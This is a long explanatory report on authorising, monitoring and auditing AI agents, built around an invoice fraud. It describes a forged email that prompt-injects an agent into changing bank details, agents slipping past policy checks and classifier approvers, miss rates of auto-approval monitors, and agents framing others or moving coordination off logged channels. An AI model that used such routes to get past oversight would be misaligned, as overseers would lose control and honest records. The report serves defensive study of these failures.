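The programmer Norm Hardy described a similar failure in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. A user who had no right to change the billing file named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from one party and used it for another who lacked it.

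Prompt injection can turn an agent into a confused deputy. The agent may be allowed to read an email, but the sender has no right to direct the agent's actions. If the agent treats the email as an instruction anyway, the sender can use whatever permissions the agent holds at that moment. The harm depends more on what the agent can do after reading the text than on how clever the text is. An agent that can only read and summarise invoices may produce a wrong summary, while one that can also pay them may send money to a thief.

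Surapani and colleagues describe how a read-only task can end in a payment. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. The sub-agent has its own valid credential, so the payment service accepts the call. Every program in the chain has proved its identity, but the sub-agent has acted with more authority than the user gave the first agent.

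In the firm's case, the fraud did not require the agent to gain any authority. Each token was genuine, unexpired, within the manager's limit and tied to the account on file, but the agent had already changed that account to the fraudster's. All 18 payments therefore carried valid tokens, even though the manager had granted the tokens to pay what the firm owed and none of the payments did so.

Filters that look for suspicious text reduce the number of attacks that get through, but a forged change of account can read exactly like a real one. Other defences restrict what outside text can bring about:

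- The system can label every input with its source, and the enforcement point can then check whether that source has the authority to prompt the action.
- An agent can lose its permission to write, send or pay once it has read untrusted content, until someone authorises it again.
- A system called CaMeL derives the steps of a task from the user's own request and runs them in a separate interpreter, so that text the agent reads later cannot change them.

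The second defence is hard to apply to the invoice agent, because the agent reads outside mail all day and would need fresh authorisation for almost every payment. Fixing the steps in advance would stop an email from adding a change of bank details to a job that only involved paying invoices. It would not help if updating accounts were part of the job, since the fraudster could supply a false account number without changing the steps. The firm would then need a rule about where account numbers may come from.

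Injected text can also outlast the task in which it arrived. If an agent saves the text to memory, the agent may treat it as trusted background in a later session, after the original token has expired and been replaced. Surapani and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a malicious instruction copied itself from one agent to the next. Each agent that passes on such an instruction may be using a valid identity.

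### Seven requirements and the two largest gaps

Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for authorising agents (R1 to R7) and compare existing mechanisms against them. They derive the requirements from established security principles, such as least privilege and the prevention of confused deputies. The requirements include the agent's identity (R1), limits on what separately permitted actions can achieve together (R4) and enforcement (R6). They are based on the idea that a person should be able to delegate a bounded task, see how the agent used its authority, intervene while it works and contest the result.

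Cloud providers' access controls are the closest thing to such a system in wide use. Amazon's service can restrict an agent to certain groups of actions, Google's can tie separate credentials to separate tools, and Microsoft's can give an agent a role with set permissions. Surapani and colleagues find that these services satisfy parts of R1 and provide a coarse form of R6. A service that receives a call can identify the agent that sent it, but not the task that justifies it or what the person at the start of the chain delegated. These controls also don't check whether a call is safe given what the agent has read or done before.

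The review names enforcement while the agent runs and limits on aggregation as the main unresolved gaps. Aggregation applies to information as well as to the small payments that together exceed a limit. An assistant with permission to read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that is not stated in any one of those sources. Narrowing each permission does not solve this, because the assistant needs to combine sources to be useful. Surapani and colleagues list possible remedies, including query budgets, labels that follow data from tool to tool, and human approval for sensitive conclusions, but consider none of them settled.

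The assessment is based on 89 sources selected from about 180, and many of the newer designs exist only as preprints or drafts. Some of the gaps may close quickly, since experimental systems such as Progent and AgentBound already check individual calls against written policies. Someone still has to write a policy that matches what the user wanted.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The firm and its bank have both agreed that the agent may pay invoices, but in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a customer wants an agent to shop on a website and the website's owner refuses to allow it. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional Assistant that can find and buy products in a customer's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Perplexity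 declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

Amazon then tried a technical barrier. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged in its complaint that Perplexity released an update to bypass the barrier within 24 hours of its introduction on 19 August 2025. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

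Amazon and Perplexity understand delegation differently. Amazon holds that a customer's consent cannot override the site owner's refusal. This fits the rule that authority only shrinks, because a customer who has no right to bring an agent into the store cannot pass that right on. Perplexity holds that the customer is using their own account with the help of a tool, as they might let a browser fill in an address. On that view, nobody new has entered the store, so Amazon's refusal to admit Perplexity is irrelevant.

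On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which users' consent did not protect a company that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. The injunction never took effect because the appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, paused it within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

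On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the court's reasoning depends on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer and fetches Amazon's pages. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the user, with the Assistant's help, accesses Amazon's computers. They also concluded that the Assistant itself could not count as the one gaining access, because the CFAA concerns access by a person, "[h]owever advanced" the tool.

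The court also considered the customers. The CFAA carries criminal as well as civil liability, so a ruling for Amazon could have exposed shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's warning that a ban would impair consumer choice and hold back a new technology. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as right about both the law and the technology. Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who had called the March decision "a shockingly poor effort", wrote in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the appeals court seemed to agree.

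The court limited its ruling to "access" under the CFAA and to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon, and left other claims open, so the ruling does not establish that a user's permission always outweighs a platform's refusal. A court might rule differently on an agent that does the same shopping from its maker's own servers, and Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such direct connections. Customers might not be able to tell the two designs apart. Rijo (2026) points out in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service.

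On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then turned to contract law. In September, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions its customers have accepted. Constantin adds that Amazon also filed an amended complaint that month, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how those servers communicate with Amazon's, the accusation could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

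Amazon also objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage. Secure storage may protect the password, but an agent using a customer's ordinary login can still do whatever the customer can do on the site, unless something else restricts it. Only Amazon could issue a token limited to, say, one purchase of up to €50, and it would first have to agree to let the agent in.

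## Whether human approval works as a safeguard

When a tier scheme requires human approval for an action, the safeguard depends on a person reading the request and deciding whether to approve it. This works only if the request shows what the action will do, and if the person understands it, has time to think and can refuse without penalty.

Many approval requests don't show what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and links 105 of them to problems with user review. In most of those 105 cases, users had let the agent approve everything automatically, but in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but whoever approves it allows anything the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval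 prompts in commercial products similarly show a raw command on a single line.

Every refusal delays a developer who has a deadline, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust. Agents also tend to look for another route after a refusal. This is useful if the person objected to one particular step, but a person who objected to the aim will have to refuse again.

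### Fifty minutes or eight hours

Suppose a reviewer gets 200 requests a day and spends 15 seconds on each:

200 × 15 s = 3,000 s = 50 minutes.

If the agent becomes ten times as busy, the same reviewer needs

2,000 × 15 s = 30,000 s = 8 hours 20 minutes,

which is more than a working day without a break. Fifteen seconds is not much, either. The cost rule for the invoice agent allowed four minutes per invoice, and at that pace even 200 requests would take over 13 hours. The firm could hire more reviewers or have the agent ask less often. If it does neither, the reviewers will simply have to read faster.

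### What users of a coding agent approve

The most detailed public figures come from the AI company Anthropic and concern its coding agent, Claude Code, which originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These figures don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. However, the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, so they evidently read some requests more critically than others.

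Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the firm's employee did no better, asking for approval would be worthwhile under the cost rule only above about €3,700, not €500.

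The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the set-up was just as artificial at the start. However, testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

Many users stop reviewing individual actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

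This makes sense for code, which a developer can usually restore to an earlier version, but not for a bank transfer. Also, not every interruption is a safety check. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

### Trust in wrong answers

Even a rested reviewer may trust the agent too much. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. Some models were consistently right and others consistently wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback,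 they followed the accurate model 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

An employee who approves payments is usually in the second situation, and may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money. The experiment was harsher than office work in one respect, because the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible, while an invoice agent normally just submits its request.

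Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied something closer to approving an agent's work. They gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Some defects were silent, meaning the code still passed the automatic checks. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but resolved just 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of those they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

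Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failed task and the defective one. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people are more careful after a visible failure and that this caution fades quickly once the agent's work looks normal again.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most evidence on oversight comes from artificial tasks like this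 one. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how well staff in an accounts department would catch errors, although people miss many plausible-looking errors across the studies.

### A second model as approver

Users of coding agents often have to choose between constant prompts and automated review they can't see into, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code's auto mode, an example of automated review, would become the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans.

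In auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, harmless operations such as reading a file go ahead at once, and so do edits to files inside the project. Every other action goes to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow it. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

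An automated approver can make two kinds of error, missing a dangerous action or blocking a harmless one. Besides Anthropic's own tests, there are results from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that attacked the classifier at Anthropic's request, and from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, who tested it independently:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
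|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% | – |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
| Apollo's artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% | – |
| Ji and colleagues: all 253 actions | 81.0% | – |
| Ji and colleagues: the 160 actions the classifier judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |

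The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. Ji and colleagues got much worse results because they chose tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted extent was not. Also, over a third of the agents' actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier does not check. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file. This test dates from April 2026, before some of the improvements Anthropic reported in August, so its rates may no longer hold.

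The false alarms determine how much work is left for people. Suppose 20 out of 2,000 requests a day are dangerous, and a person spends four minutes checking each one the classifier flags. With a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the person would spend an hour and 40 minutes checking about 25 requests, and three or four dangerous actions would get through. With the rates from the last row of the table, checking about 640 requests would take more than 42 hours, and 14 dangerous actions would still get through.

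### When the approver shares the agent's blind spots

A second check is most valuable if it fails in different cases from the first. The chance that a bad action gets past both is

P(agent errs) × P(approver misses it, given that the agent erred).

If an agent obeys 2% of forged emails and the approver independently misses 17% of the resulting actions, 0.34% of the emails succeed. If the approver is fooled by every email that fools the agent, the rate stays at 2%. This could happen if both are versions of the same model or rely on the same false information.

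Anthropic tries to prevent this by showing the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read, so neither can persuade it to approve an action. But it also can't see where a detail came from. In the invoice example, an approver with the same inputs would see an instruction to keep supplier records up to date, followed by a new account number. Without the email, a forged change of account would look the same as a genuine one.

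The instruction itself could also mislead the classifier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. It could easily treat an instruction to "keep supplier records up to date" as agreement to a change of account.

People can also share a model's blind spots. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those, or 5%. They stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. Using both checks would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. A reviewer who received only a few doubtful cases might do better than testers in the middle of a long series. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

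### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires human oversight of some AI systems but leaves its form largely open. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) sets out the article's main requirements for agents in finance. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. More autonomous systems must have stronger oversight, and either the developer or the firm using the system may put the measures in place. The people in charge of oversight must also have real authority to stop the system, so an agent that nobody has the authority to stop breaches Article 14 even if it never does any harm.

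Under the article, these people should also remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. They don't generally have to approve every action, and could hardly do so with a very autonomous agent. In practice, on Anthropic's public interface for developers, people were involved in some form in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Most of these uses are probably not high-risk in the Act's sense, but the figures show that stronger oversight of an autonomous agent can't just mean more requests for approval. It might mean tighter limits on what the agent can do, or staff who watch it run and can halt it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also argues for supervision during operation, because testing beforehand can't cover every sequence of actions and reviewing the output misses errors.

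The firm's invoice agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply to it. Reed and colleagues hold a firm in a regulated industry responsible for using training and suitable procedures to prevent its staff from rubber-stamping an AI system's suggestions.

### Fewer and clearer requests

The poor results come mostly from frequent, routine prompts. Approval may work much better when requests are rare, concern irreversible actions and describe those actions clearly. The testers' higher catch rate early in a session supports this. The 39% rejection rate for plans may also support it, although users can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

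Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). That could greatly reduce the reviewer's workload. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls on its developer interface were irreversible. At that rate, 2,000 actions would produce 16 requests, which a reviewer could check in just over an hour at four minutes each. But nearly half of those tool calls were for software engineering, and the rate may differ for other work. Most of an invoice agent's payments are irreversible, so the firm would also need other criteria, such as the payment amount or the age of the account.

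The requests can also improve. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Amazon's agent platform has a review option that lets a person change an action's details or add missing context before it goes ahead. Other products ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. This reduces the number of requests, but an approved plan to "pay this week's invoices" would have covered all the fraudulent payments. None of these figures comes from directly comparing a few clear requests with many vague ones, so it is uncertain how much approval would improve.

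### One payment of €480

If the firm had required approval for every payment, an employee would have seen a request to pay €480 to a supplier the firm had used for years, with an invoice attached. The account number would have matched the firm's records because the agent had already changed them. Even with four minutes to review the request, full attention and complete freedom to refuse, the employee would have had no reason to reject it.

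An employee who saw all 18 requests together might have wondered why one supplier was sending so many invoices for the same amount. The pattern would have been easier to miss if the requests had been spread among 200 a day or divided between two reviewers. The log would also have recorded the approvals, making the fraudulent payments look properly authorised.

A better request would have shown that the supplier's account number had changed the day before because of an email. Asking before the change would have been better still, but even a careful reading of the email might not have exposed the forgery. The employee would have had to call the supplier on a number the firm already had, which takes longer than 15 seconds but provides information the forger does not control.

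## What an audit log can and cannot establish

A few weeks after the fraud, the real supplier asks why nobody has paid its invoices. The firm and the software company have to reconstruct what the agent did, starting with the audit log. How much they can learn depends on choices made long before the fraud about which details to record, who keeps the log and who can change it.

### Five questions for an auditor

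Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five questions that an auditor has to answer before reaching a defensible verdict on an agent's action:

| Question | What the log needs | Example from the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Each relevant action, with its details | The old and new account numbers |
| In what context? | Retries, refusals, approvals and handovers | Any earlier attempt that a check had blocked |
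| Did it comply with the rules? | Every field that the rules refer to | The person who approved the change |
| Who was responsible? | The chain from the user to the program that acted | The main agent that instructed the sub-agent |
| Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against later changes | Proof that nobody edited the entry after the complaint |

An entry that reads "supplier record updated" records the action but not the account number, so an auditor cannot tell where later payments went. Logs can also easily lose context. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, the auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way round them. If the log shows no retry, there may have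 been none, or the system may not have recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a task, but regard this as an open problem.

They consider all five conditions necessary, so excellent protection against tampering does not make up for a missing account number. By their own assessment, none of the 11 earlier approaches they compared meets all five. South and colleagues' delegation tokens, for example, cover the moment of authorisation but not what happens afterwards.

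### A missing approver

Suppose the firm had required a named employee to approve every change of bank details, and its log had four fields: time, operation, supplier and amount. The entry for the forged change would then contain a time, the words "change bank details" and the supplier's name.

An employee may have approved the change a minute earlier, or nobody may have approved it. The entry is identical in both cases, so the auditor can't determine from the log whether the agent complied with the rule.

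Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let *F* be the set of fields needed to check a rule π, and let *L* be the log. If any field in *F* is missing from every entry that could help to decide the rule, then

π(*L*) = ⊥,

where ⊥ means "undecidable". The relevant entries include any separate record of approvals, so the approver's name doesn't have to be in the same entry as the change. But it has to be somewhere. A million further entries with the same four fields would not help.

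The same test works for other rules the firm might want to check:

| Rule | Missing from the four-field log | Can an auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays more than €10,000 | Nothing | Yes |
| An employee approves every change of bank details | Approver | No |
| An employee approves once payments to one account exceed €500 in 30 days | Account number, approver | No |
| An employee approves any use of an account number from an outside email | Source of the number, approver | No |

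The log lets an auditor check only one rule in four. With three more fields (approver, account number and source of the number), an auditor could check all of them. But the firm has to add those fields in advance, because it can't go back after a fraud and record where an account number came from.

A log can have every field the proposition requires and still be poor evidence of oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof that people supervise their AI systems. It calls instead for a named reviewer, their authority to decide, the events that trigger a review, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Even a named reviewer may have approved something dangerous, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment.

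The framework also covers only rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. It does not cover a rule such as "Pay only genuine invoices", because whether an invoice is genuine depends on facts outside the firm's systems. The log can show whether the account number matched the supplier record, but the numbers matched for all 18 fraudulent payments.

### Linking entries with hashes

The software company keeps the log and may have to pay for the loss, so it has a motive to insert an approval that nobody gave. A hash chain can expose such an edit.

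A hash function turns any text into a short code, called its hash. The same text always produces the same hash, while a small change produces a completely different one. It is practically impossible to find two texts with the same hash. In a chain, the hash of each entry covers both the entry's text and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(entry *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

The log of the invoice agent might begin as follows, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones:

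| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read email from supplier | 0000 | 3f9a |
| 2 | Changed supplier's bank details, approver: none | 3f9a | b27c |
| 3 | Paid €480 to supplier | b27c | 91e0 |
| 4 | Paid €480 to supplier | 91e0 | c85d |

Somebody now replaces "none" in entry 2 with an employee's name:

1. The altered text has a new hash, say 5d14, which doesn't match the b27c stored with the entry.
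2. The forger replaces b27c with 5d14. Entry 2 looks fine again, but the hash of entry 3 was computed from b27c, so it no longer matches.
3. The forger corrects entry 3, which breaks entry 4, and so on to the end of the log.

An auditor who recomputes the chain from the beginning will find the first mismatch, unless the forger has recomputed every later hash. A computer can recompute the hashes for thousands of entries in well under a second. If the software company holds the only copy, it can change entry 2, recompute the later hashes and hand over a chain with no mismatches.

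Digital signatures make it harder to alter a log without detection. The program that writes the log signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with a matching public key. An intruder who can edit the file but doesn't have the secret key cannot sign the altered entries. Nian and colleagues rank signatures highest on their scale of protection, above hash chains, logs that only allow additions, and logs with no protection. But if the software company holds the key, it can rewrite the log and sign the new version.

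Someone other than the log's owner needs a copy of the latest hash to detect changes the owner makes. The software company could send this hash to the firm and its bank every hour. The hash depends on all the earlier entries, so it commits the company to the whole history without revealing any of it. If the company later rewrites entry 2, the chain will no longer produce the hash the bank holds. The company could still alter entries made since it last sent a hash without being detected.

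*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses this idea in a system for auditing groups of agents and robots. At regular intervals, the system computes one hash over a batch of messages. The machine's vendor, the algorithm's supplier, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same hash. These parties are likely to blame each other after an accident, so they are less likely to all agree to falsify the record.

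### Actions that never reached the log

Deleting an entry from the middle of a chain breaks it, but an action that nobody recorded leaves no trace. Guda and colleagues reduce this problem by numbering the events in each case, so a lost entry leaves a gap. Their system also makes one entry before a tool call and another after it. If the system crashes in between, the auditor sees a call that started and never finished.

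An auditor can provably check compliance from the log if every tool call goes through the component that writes it. A forgotten script that contacts a bank directly would break this assumption. Its calls would never receive a number, so their absence would leave no gap in the numbering.

The firm can look for such calls by comparing its log with records that other organisations keep. If the bank statement shows 18 payments and the log shows 17, one payment bypassed the log. This method works well for payments but not for an agent that reads a confidential file, because no outsider sends the firm a record of the files its agents have opened.

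Hashes and signatures protect false entries just as well as true ones. If the agent's program had logged the change of bank details as "requested by supplier", the chain would prove only that nobody had altered the entry since, not that the supplier had requested anything.

### What it costs to record every call

The argument of *Auditable Agents* rests on three sets of results, all from tools that members of the same research group built.

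A program scanned the source code of six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that software without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan supports it only indirectly because it didn't measure the quality of anyone's logs. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and the six projects include research software such as Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of human behaviour. The results are therefore weak evidence about the logs of commercial agents.

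Aegis is an enforcement point that checks each tool call and writes a signed, hash-chained record of it. In 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. For an agent that makes 2,000 calls a day, the checks would add about 17 seconds a day. The delay is therefore a weak reason not to keep a proper log, although these figures don't include the cost of storing the records or paying people to read them.

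Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared collection and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, 2,000 harmless calls a day would produce 24 false alarms. By the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, and that limit applies only to attacks similar to those in the collection.

The third set of results covers cases in which the log is missing. The method, implicit execution tracing, has to be in place before anything goes wrong. While each agent writes, the system slightly biases its choice of words in a pattern tied to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later use these patterns to work out which agent wrote which part of the text. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned about 82–87% of the word fragments to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it scored 22–24% on a measure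 of attribution to agents, which is better than the 0–4% for other methods but far too low to base a claim for damages on.

The method identifies who wrote a text, which is only part of what an auditor needs. It can't restore a missing approval or show that a record is intact. A request to pay €480 is probably too short to contain much of a statistical pattern. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested the parts separately and have not yet run a complete audit of a deployed system.

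### From the payment back to the email

Aegis records which agent made a call, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it. In the two-agent version of the invoice system, the bank's records would show that the sub-agent made 18 payments. To trace those payments back to the forged email, an auditor would need both agents' logs and a way to match their entries.

Guda and colleagues ran into this problem with agents that check the identity of applicants for consumer credit. Every tool call was logged, but the entries weren't linked to specific applications. Starting from a rejected applicant, an auditor could not reliably find the documents and policy checks behind the decision. The team discovered this through an internal audit rather than a simulated attack. It then added a case number to every tool call, so auditors could reconstruct the whole chain from that number alone. The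 repair took a lot of work because the team had to update each tool to accept the number.

A common case number is harder to introduce when the agents belong to different companies. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output while another company controls the logs of the earlier steps. Whether a court can order that company to disclose them depends on liability law. The names recorded for the agents may also be unreliable. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) write in *Who Governs the Machine?* that agents pass instructions and credentials to one another along chains that are rarely verified cryptographically.

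### One loss with several causes

Even with a complete chain, an auditor has to decide which link caused the loss. One common method is to give the log to a language model and ask which agent made the mistake. Du and Chen cite the Who&When benchmark, on which the best of these judges named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. They argue that the question is often wrong because it assumes a single culprit.

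Their system, Audita, works as follows:

1. Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends.
2. After an incident, the operator defines the harm as a condition that the record can satisfy, such as "the firm has paid €480 to an account that isn't the supplier's".
3. Audita follows the citations back from the harm and discards any message whose effect never contributed to it.
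4. For the remaining messages, it calculates whether the harm would have occurred without them. A failure to act, such as a missing order to stop, can also count as a cause.
5. It reruns the events without each suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls.
6. It compares each agent's conduct with a list of duties that the operator registered in advance.

Step 4 yields a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1:

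ρ = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|).

*X* is a minimal set of messages that would have had to change to prevent the harm, and *W* is the set of other messages that must be held fixed for the comparison to work. The vertical bars stand for the number of messages in each set. An agent's score is the highest ρ for any set *X* that includes one of its messages.

Each fraudulent payment required both the main agent to change the bank details and the sub-agent to make the payment. Preventing either action would have prevented the fraud, so both agents score 1. The scores measure how much each agent mattered and don't have to add up to 1. If two agents had independently entered the same false account number, stopping only one of them would have changed nothing. *X* would then contain both messages, and each agent would score ½.

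An agent can have a high score without being at fault. The sub-agent paid the account on file, as instructed, so it was a cause of the loss but breached no duty. The main agent would have breached a duty if the firm had registered a rule against unapproved changes of bank details. The firm had no such rule, so on this point Audita would find no breach by any agent. In one of Du and Chen's experiments, changing only the registered duties reversed the finding of fault in 69.8% of cases, even though the causes stayed the same.

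### How well Audita assigns responsibility

Du and Chen tested the system on agents that solve school mathematics problems. A planner divides up the work, three solvers calculate answers, an aggregator combines them and a verifier checks the result. The researchers introduced faults and looked at the runs that ended badly. In 138 of 145 cases, a solver and the aggregator had caused the failure together. (The paper gives a range of 95–98% for its three sets of runs, but in one of them the count is 43 out of 47, which is 91%.)

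The table shows how far each method's scores were from the true degrees of responsibility, with 0 as a perfect result:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model asked to name a culprit | 0.589 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, a way of dividing credit from game theory | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without them | 0.159 |

Part of this advantage comes from the test's design. The "true" degrees of responsibility follow the same theory that Audita uses, and the aggregator counts as a joint cause largely because Du and Chen gave it a duty that, if met, would have prevented the failure. A method that can identify only one cause is bound to do badly on this test.

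Another result depends less on the theory. In 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible, Audita assigned no blame, while the language models named someone every time, even though their instructions explicitly allowed the answer "none". A firm that asks a model which of its agents was at fault can therefore expect a name even when none was.

Forged messages added to an unsigned log framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. The same forgeries had no effect on the signed log, because Audita ignored messages that failed signature verification. Deleting messages widened the range of possible responsibility that Audita reported, but never led it to clear a guilty agent.

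An agent that holds a valid key can do more damage by misbehaving during the incident itself. For instance, it can make its harmful action conditional on another agent sending a proper message, which makes the innocent agent a cause of the harm. In all 600 trials of such attacks, the innocent agent received a responsibility score of 1. Audita still didn't classify it as at fault, because it had breached no duty.

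Audita can't detect influence outside the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination out of that channel, Audita could no longer detect 0.157 of the responsibility, though it did not shift that share onto anyone else. Audita also requires a harm that occurs at a definite time. It would not handle an agent that chose slightly overpriced suppliers for a year, unless someone defined a threshold at which the extra cost became an incident.

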